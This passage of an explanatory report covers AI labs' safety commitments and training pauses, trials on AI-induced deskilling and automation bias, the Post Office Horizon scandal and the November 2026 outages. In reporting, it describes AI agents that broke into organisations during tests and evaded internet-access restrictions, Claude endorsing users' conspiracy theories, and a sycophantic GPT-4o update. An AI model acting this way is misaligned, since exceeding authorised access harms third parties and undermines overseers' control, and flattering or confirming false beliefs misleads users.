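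Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct evidence that rivalry changed a safety policy, because a senior manager named it as a reason. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, but the timing alone does not show that investors influenced the change. Most of Anthropic's largest compute contracts came after February, so those contracts cannot explain the change, though they could make it harder to bring the pledge back.

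There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's decision, because if only the most careful developer pauses, the others may set the industry's standards and train the strongest models. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and an exception for close competition covers that situation. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the pace of improvement. Mowshowitz notes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that the only step it will take by itself is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 9 November, the day before it announced the price range for its shares, Anthropic released two more models.

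### Pauses despite competition

Developers sometimes paused work despite rivalry, as two did in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three organisations.

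OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

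These decisions meant that OpenAI gave up a product launch while it was trying to win investors before Anthropic's share sale, and may have left expensive chips idle. It had no assurance that Google or Anthropic would wait. In the simplest race model, a developer in a close contest would have carried on.

But safety and commercial interest also overlapped. A business was unlikely to want an agent that ignored its instructions, and another public break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will give up some speed after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that they would do so for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

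The pauses were also short. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz ranked it close to Anthropic's newest model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem quickly or lowered its standard for release. Test results for both versions against the same release criteria would help settle this.

### What documents can prove about cause

Companies write most of these documents to persuade somebody. A laboratory that weakens a safety rule may prefer to blame its rivals, because competition sounds like a better excuse than profit. If it delays a model, it may prefer to cite safety and not mention that the model was also unreliable or too expensive to run. Even a sincere explanation may leave out reasons that its writers did not notice.

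Regulators' requirements also shape prospectuses. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compares the confidential drafts of Anthropic's prospectus with the public versions. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October. On 2 November it filled in the table, which totaled $895.4 billion, and separately estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed amount. An investor who read only the October version would have lacked much of the information needed to judge how much a pause might cost. Regulators often prompt such changes during their reviews, though a company can also make them for its own reasons.

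Comparing drafts can show when a company changed its account, but not what it would have done without pressure from investors or rivals. Internal records of the options it rejected would be more useful. If OpenAI's managers had approved a longer test of the April 2025 update and then cancelled the test when they heard of a rival's launch, there would be a strong case that competition caused the mistake. Poor procedures would be a more likely explanation if the managers had never considered a longer test.

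Investment contracts come closest to this kind of evidence, because they state the consequences of a decision before anyone makes it. SoftBank's terms made up to $20 billion of its investment depend on OpenAI's restructuring. They do not show that OpenAI would have kept its old structure without SoftBank, since its managers had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017. The deadline in those terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish in 2025, but the attorneys general still obtained a different structure from the one OpenAI first proposed.

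## Experiments on whether reliance on AI weakens skill and oversight

Anthropic's prospectus leaves open how regular use of AI affects people's minds, but researchers have begun randomised trials of its effects on skill. A trainee who relies on AI may never learn a skill, an expert may lose one, and either may fail to notice when the AI is wrong. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a radiologist with intact skills may still approve a bad reading at the end of a long shift, and a novice who has learned little may be suspicious enough to check everything.

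### Whether people learn less with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The researchers divided about 50 classes into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Another used a GPT-4 tutor that had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The third had only books and notes. After each practice period, all the pupils took an exam without help.

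The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The last column compares each AI group's exam score with that of the pupils who had only books and notes.

| Group | Practice | Unaided exam | Exam difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 | – |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
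| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

The plain chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by about half but lowered their exam scores by 17 per cent. The pupils who used it did not think they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues think they used it as a crutch, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores. It gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, but its logical errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on pupils' results on the matching exam problem.

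The tutor removed nearly all of the harm, so a different design can protect learning. Pupils more than doubled their practice scores with it, but did no better in the exam than pupils who used a textbook.

Adults learning a new skill at work may have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Those who could use it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a later quiz taken without AI. The sample size and p-value imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the loss could be trivial or very large. Shen and Tamkin report an effect size of 0.74, meaning that the gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group.

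The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill programmers most need to find faults in AI-written code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The result is somewhat more credible because employees of an AI company had little commercial reason to look for it. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

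A newer and larger set of trials used GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems online. Some could consult GPT-5 on the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who worked alone throughout.

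That experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and hardly anyone with GPT-5 would score that low. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the people who worked alone but only 3 per cent of those with AI, so more weak students remained in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, everyone took a short test before anyone used AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 against 77 per cent, for an effect size of 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.36). People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

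The experiment is better evidence about effort just after people lose access to AI than about lasting damage to skill. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make adults forget the arithmetic they learned at school. The participants had probably missed some practice or lost patience, and they had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

How people used AI seemed to matter in both trials. In Liu and colleagues' trial, participants who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The four programmers who left all the coding to AI averaged 39 per cent on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, compared with 65 per cent for the seven who asked only about concepts. But people chose how to use the AI, and the more curious ones may have learned more in any case.

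Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 participants, scores rose by 17 per cent among learners who received hints written by ChatGPT and by 1.85 per cent among those who received no help. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), a randomised study of college students, found that an AI tutor outperformed a class that followed the same teaching principles. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), found smaller benefits. Practising until they got three answers in a row right did not by itself improve pupils' scores on a later test, and adding an AI tutor to this routine produced only marginally significant gains.

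These results are compatible with the harm in Turkey because the successful tools were built to teach, while the ordinary chatbots most people use at work are built to answer. Stronger models may not change this much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, although even the newer versions it compared are now well behind the best models.

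Without an experiment, it is hard to know how much skill a school's pupils have lost or gained by using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an attempt to compare students' marks on assignments for which they could use AI with those in supervised exams. The assignment marks were much higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from AI.

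### Whether people lose skills they had

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancer).

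Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

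This was an observational before-and-after comparison. It did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and it had no similar group of doctors who went without it. The detection rate might have fallen because of the season, a change in the patients or some other change at the centres. The doctors were also busier, and tired doctors may miss more. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

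A change in the mix of patients could produce a similar drop without any loss of skill. Suppose a doctor always finds adenomas in 35 per cent of older patients and 20 per cent of younger ones. If half of her unaided examinations are of older patients, her detection rate is 27.5 per cent. If the clinic then uses AI for most older patients, so that they make up only a fifth of her unaided examinations, the rate falls to 23 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, though this couldn't remove the effect of any unrecorded ones. After the adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower once AI had been introduced.

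*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before they used AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results at the end differed significantly from those at the start.

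For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The trial is therefore good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It wasn't randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while working without it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors would be at their weakest just after their hospital's AI failed, but they might recover with practice.

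Two other observational studies are more reassuring. A Japanese study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, though the doctors may also have improved through experience. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Poland and concluded that those who trained with AI did better later. The colonoscopy studies don't establish that AI generally erodes expert skill. They also concern a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor does the rest, and software that performs the whole task would leave the doctor much less practice.

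### Whether people catch the machine's errors

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Laws and company policies often address this by requiring a person to review the machine's decisions. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its 10 errors but wrongly overrules it in 5 per cent of the cases it got right. She corrects five errors and adds 4.5, so the total falls only from 10 to 9.5. If a better model is right in 98 cases and she reviews in the same way, she corrects one error and adds 4.9, so the total rises from two to almost six. As AI improves, a reviewer therefore has to become more selective about when to overrule it, but errors also become so rare that she stops looking for them.

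Radiologists showed strong automation bias in one experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

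Training in AI may not be enough to guard against its errors either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 21). Real errors might be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, and would occur in fewer than half of cases.

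The Turkish pupils made the same mistake, and had less knowledge to help them avoid it. Judging from Bastani and colleagues' figures, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 36 points out of 100 higher than pupils with books on practice problems it always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on problems where its logic was always wrong.

People can also make too little use of good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose difficult cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who wanted only to diagnose these written cases accurately should have trusted the model more, though with real patients no one has already selected the relevant facts.

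Trials with public officials give less cause for concern about automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. They may still have trusted both too much. A recent national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits may also have made the civil servants unusually wary of algorithms.

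In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score for the person arrested. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. But following the algorithm that produced it alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The algorithm was a simple formula, much less capable than a modern language model.

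*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

Requiring a person to approve each decision is thus a weak safeguard if its only purpose is accuracy, and it may become weaker as models improve. It can still give citizens someone to appeal to, but even a skilled official who sees 300 files a day has no time to listen to them. Officials might do better to examine only the appeals and a random sample of the other cases.

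### What people hand over in real conversations

People consult AI about their marriages, beliefs and moral choices, as well as about problems with right answers like those in laboratory tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. Some of the researchers, including the two lead authors, worked at Anthropic.

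The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", in which a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations instead of people. One model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, it was mild if the AI failed to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. For actions, it was mild if the user asked whether to send a message now and severe if they handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

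Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

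The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then complained that "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

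The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human reader's rating, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate a moderate case from a severe one. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have believed a conspiracy theory or sent an angry message after talking to a friend instead.

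In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because of a change in Claude, in its users or in the kind of person who leaves ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to others. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could therefore encourage risky conversations, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update of GPT-4o.

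Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a loss of control directly, but it measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment, because a person could hold accurate beliefs and act on his own values while having no influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deskilling. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but may still go where he wants.

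### Which institutions need people who can work unaided

An institution needs people who can work without AI if the AI could fail suddenly and the work can't wait. This is true of a control room for ambulances or the electricity grid, while a marketing department can usually wait until the system returns. Each shift needs enough people with this skill, and they have to practise it. For this reason, as Bastani and colleagues note, America's aviation regulator has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot.

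Courts, auditors and regulators also need unaided skill because part of their job is to find other people's errors. Suppose a tax office's AI makes 100 mistakes, and two auditors each miss 20 per cent of them. If their misses are unrelated, four mistakes get past both on average. If both auditors rely on the same model and miss the same cases, 20 do. Each auditor still misses 20 per cent, so testing them individually would not detect the change.

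An institution can also lose its ability to work without AI even if no individual loses any skill. A hospital with ten radiologists might replace seven of them with AI. The remaining three could pass every test of skill and still be too few to read the day's scans if the system stopped. The hospital might also stop hiring trainees, and that loss would appear only when the three retired. Trials lasting an hour or a school term can't measure these losses, and the longest of the colonoscopy studies lasted less than four years.

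Laboratory studies also can't show whether people have the power to act on what they know. An experiment might find that benefits officers spot nine out of ten of an AI's errors, but it wouldn't show whether their managers would believe them. An institution may trust its software over its own staff, as Britain's Post Office did for years. The experiment would also leave out the supplier's contract, the cost of moving to another system, and the services that have closed because the software made them seem unnecessary. These factors matter at least as much as skill to the argument that societies come to depend on systems they can't stop.

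Experiments on whole institutions could answer some of these questions. A health service with 40 hospitals could choose 20 at random to work without AI for one day a month. After two years, it could switch the AI off in all 40 for a day, with staff ready to turn it back on, and compare delays, missed diagnoses and the number of patients sent elsewhere. If the hospitals that had practised coped much better, other services would have good reason to pay for such days. If every hospital failed, the health service would know that it could no longer switch the AI off safely. The experiment would not show whether voters or their representatives could make the health service change how it uses AI.

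## Case reports of failures in software that institutions depended on

Institutions seldom switch off a system they rely on to test how they would cope, but when one fails by itself, courts and engineers record what went wrong. Two cases are well documented. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system, contributed to the convictions of hundreds of innocent British shopkeepers. In November 2026, a run of outages hit Microsoft, three other organisations and American air travel within six days.

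### How Horizon turned faults into debts

The Post Office, a company owned by the British state, began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. ICL, a British company owned by Fujitsu of Japan, had built the software. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record every stamp they sold and every pension they paid out. At the end of each accounting period, they compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon calculated. If the cash fell short, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

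Some of the shortfalls shown by Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, were not real. In October 2015, a subpostmaster in the Scottish village of Dalmellington was recording the transfer of £8,000 to a small outreach branch. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, and showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later found 112 such cases in 88 branches over about five years, though staff had corrected most of them.

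At first, a subpostmaster could see only about six weeks of her own branch's transactions. Fujitsu kept the full records and a log of known errors. The Post Office could ask for the records, but its contract limited the number of free requests, and it often did not ask. Fujitsu's engineers could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts without telling the subpostmaster, which the Post Office denied for years.

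The law made these records very hard to challenge. From 1984, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the rule with effect from 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not, and the evidence of Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu's logs.

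The presumption also fails to separate how often software makes errors from how likely it is to have caused a given shortfall. A system that handles 40 million transactions a week and gets one in a million wrong would make about 2,000 errors a year. If each error caused a shortfall, and theft and human error caused another 2,000, the software would be to blame for half of all shortfalls, even though it handled 99.9999 per cent of transactions correctly. A court trying a subpostmaster needs to know what share of shortfalls the software causes, but the Post Office kept offering something like the software's overall accuracy.

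More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In those cases it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Seema Misra, who was pregnant, went to prison in November 2010. Her lawyers did not see a note of a meeting that autumn between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, which included a warning that news of a bug affecting about 60 branches could harm pending court cases.

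### The 2019 judgment and the public inquiry

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and a former subpostmaster, Alan Bates, brought others together. Eventually 555 of them sued. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that there was a material risk that it had caused shortfalls. He found its first replacement only slightly better, but the version in use from 2017 far more reliable.

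The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own Act.

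The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the company maintained that its data were always accurate.

The 2024 Act helped people whom Horizon had already harmed, but left the presumption that computers work correctly in place for everyone else. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. A new rule has to distinguish a disputed accounting system from a text message or a breathalyser reading, or every routine prosecution might need a software expert.

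### When subpostmasters lost control, and when they regained it

Subpostmasters lost the ability to understand their accounts as soon as Horizon began calculating them. They regained it in 2019, when the lawsuit made Fujitsu's error records public.

Subpostmasters gradually lost the ability to contest a shortfall. The legal change of 2000 made it harder, and in 2005 the Post Office removed a feature that let them set a disputed sum aside. From then on, subpostmasters who wanted to start the next accounting period had to pay the money or accept it as a debt. They could still go to court, but losing could be expensive. Lee Castleton fought a claim for about £25,000 in 2007, lost, and went bankrupt when the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. The 555 claimants regained the ability to contest shortfalls in 2019, but most of those with convictions had to wait until 2021 or 2024.

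The subpostmasters never had the power to correct the system. Fujitsu did, and it fixed many bugs. The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting at any time. In 2013 its barrister warned that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, and the prosecutions ended over the next two years.

Neither subpostmasters nor the Post Office has fully regained the ability to stop using Horizon. A subpostmaster could do so only by giving up her business, and she often lost her savings too. Several attempts to replace the system failed, and in 2025, six years after the judgment, the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run it.

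State ownership didn't help, because ministers treated complaints as a matter for the company's managers. The claimants eventually succeeded because there were enough of them to attract outside funding and a judge could order disclosure.

### What carries over to AI

Horizon was conventional software, so an engineer with the logs could trace the Dalmellington shortfall to a particular screen, reproduce the fault and fix it. A large language model has no equivalent line of code to correct, and its developer may not be able to explain why it gave a particular answer. Somebody could also check Horizon's figure at Dalmellington by counting the cash. There is no such simple way to prove an AI system wrong when it wrongly scores a benefit claimant as a likely fraudster.

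However, a defendant who blames AI may get a more sympathetic hearing than Misra did. Judges in 2005 tended to think of computers as calculators, but most people now know that chatbots make things up.

The institutional problems in this case did not depend on how the software worked. The supplier held the records, the customer had staked its reputation on the system, and the person with the least information was held liable for its errors. A hospital or ministry that bought AI on the same terms could treat its staff in the same way.

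### Six days in November 2026

The outages of November 2026 were sudden and public, unlike the Horizon scandal, which developed slowly and hurt people one at a time. The table gives the causes that the organisations or their contractors stated. It is based mainly on KSL reporting, the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* and The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

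| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | People or flights affected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft 365 | Dormant software defect exposed by heavy load | No reliable count | 74 countries and territories |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Incompatible routers flooded the network | Over 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers in three days | United States |
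| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | No count reported | Its customers and those of other American banks |
| 17 Nov | Apple | Internal update | No count reported | App Store, Apple Music and other services |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | No count reported | One classified internal network |

KSL dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) dates it to the 12th. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises that report, puts the start at 16:20 UTC and the end of the disruption at 16:10 the next day. The dates may differ because an automatic traffic shift that helped cause the failure happened at 01:07 UTC on the 12th, when it was still the evening of the 11th in America.

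*The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) cites Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, for the number of countries. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost their email. That is probably too high, because *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* (IBTimes Australia) puts the total number of Microsoft 365 users at just over 430 million, and some of them kept at least partial access.

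The defect was in a fix that Microsoft had made in July for the gateway servers that carry its email traffic. It did no visible harm for more than three months. But under heavy load it could freeze newer servers with many processor cores, and according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had tested it on less powerful machines. On 12 November, about 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft's meeting software Teams had moved onto the same servers, and American offices were at their busiest.

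Microsoft's safety mechanism then made the outage worse by moving traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones. For example, if ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850, each receives 85. When one fails, the other nine receive about 94 each. When a second fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each, which is more than they can handle, so they all fail. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Barriers that should have contained the failure did not work, and restarted servers froze again when the waiting traffic reached them.

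No email was permanently lost in the Microsoft outage, but customers could do little except wait. CityNews reports that Canadian hospitals and the Australian federal police were among those affected. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 produced errors, and some British police forces lost access to email and online reporting and asked people to telephone instead. The forces could do this because they still had staff to answer calls.

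The next afternoon, radar and radio signals began to fail at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, and the agency stopped nearly all departures for almost five hours. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day, not all of them due to the stop. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, counted 9,132.

One kind of control worked during this failure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Controllers brought them down safely with the radios and radar that still worked. The FAA could stop the system quickly because it had a procedure for doing so and staff who could manage on reduced equipment, though the stop led to three days of disruption.

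The parties agree that new equipment at El Dorado, Arkansas, set off a flood of messages, but they disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) describes the account that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December, which is less favourable to the company. According to Bedford, an attempt to install the equipment had already failed on 21 October. When the technician returned, he did not know that the fibre-optic line was faulty, and he forced the change through. The flood then spread over a backup copper line.

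Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Burke (2026) reports in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown* that the company also denies making the router that needs a software change.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "statistically improbable" for so many critical systems to fail by pure coincidence. He did not say how often such systems normally fail. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Downdetector received nearly 6 million American complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but recorded only three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

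If major outages came at random at that typical rate, an average six-day period would have one, and the chance of five or more in any particular six days would be about 0.4 per cent. A year contains about 60 such periods, so the chance that at least one would have five or more is roughly 20 per cent. The November failures were bigger than most, so the chance of a cluster like this one is lower. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan that the November run was the worst since August 2013. Reporters were also looking for more failures by the time of the NSA's, which might have gone unnoticed in a quieter week.

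Shared suppliers explain how far each failure spread better than they explain why the failures happened close together. On 20 October, a power fault at one Google data centre in London disrupted banking apps and court video links, which all ran on the same rented computers. But no investigator has found a supplier behind all five November outages. Microsoft's defect was in its own configuration, L3Harris runs the FAA's network, and the NSA's network does not connect to the public internet.

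Old equipment contributed to the failure at the FAA, where legacy machines became unstable under the flood of messages. American officials also had a reason to stress the equipment's age, because the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wanted $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. President Trump said the "silver lining" was that Congress now seemed receptive. At Microsoft, by contrast, the newest servers were the most likely to freeze.

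The remaining explanation is hurried patching. Deutscher reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months, and each needs a patch, or repair. Attackers can use AI to work out what a published patch repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. An organisation that installs the patch without testing it, to avoid being exposed, may break something.

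When an organisation has to install many more patches, a small reduction in testing can greatly increase the number of outages. If it installs 100 patches a month and one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, it has about one outage every ten months. If it has to install 1,000 a month and less testing doubles the failure rate, it has about two outages a month.

So far, only one of the five cases has direct testimony supporting this explanation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched vulnerabilities that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Clayton and Senator Mark Warner both suggested that patching also explained the other outages, but the details of those four cases do not support this. The FAA's contractor was replacing a copper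 line due to be discontinued. Microsoft introduced its fix gradually over several weeks in July, did not say what it was for, and ruled out AI tools as a cause. Apple blamed an update and JPMorgan blamed a bug, but neither explanation shows whether anyone was in a hurry.

The evidence is also uneven because most of the investigators were examining their own organizations. Microsoft's account is detailed, but the company attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before in its first report and to planned maintenance in its final one. Nobody has published evidence that a cyberattack caused any of the five outages, and officials and the companies say none did. November's outages have not confirmed the prediction that AI-driven patching will make such weeks more common, though the prediction is reasonable.

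### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

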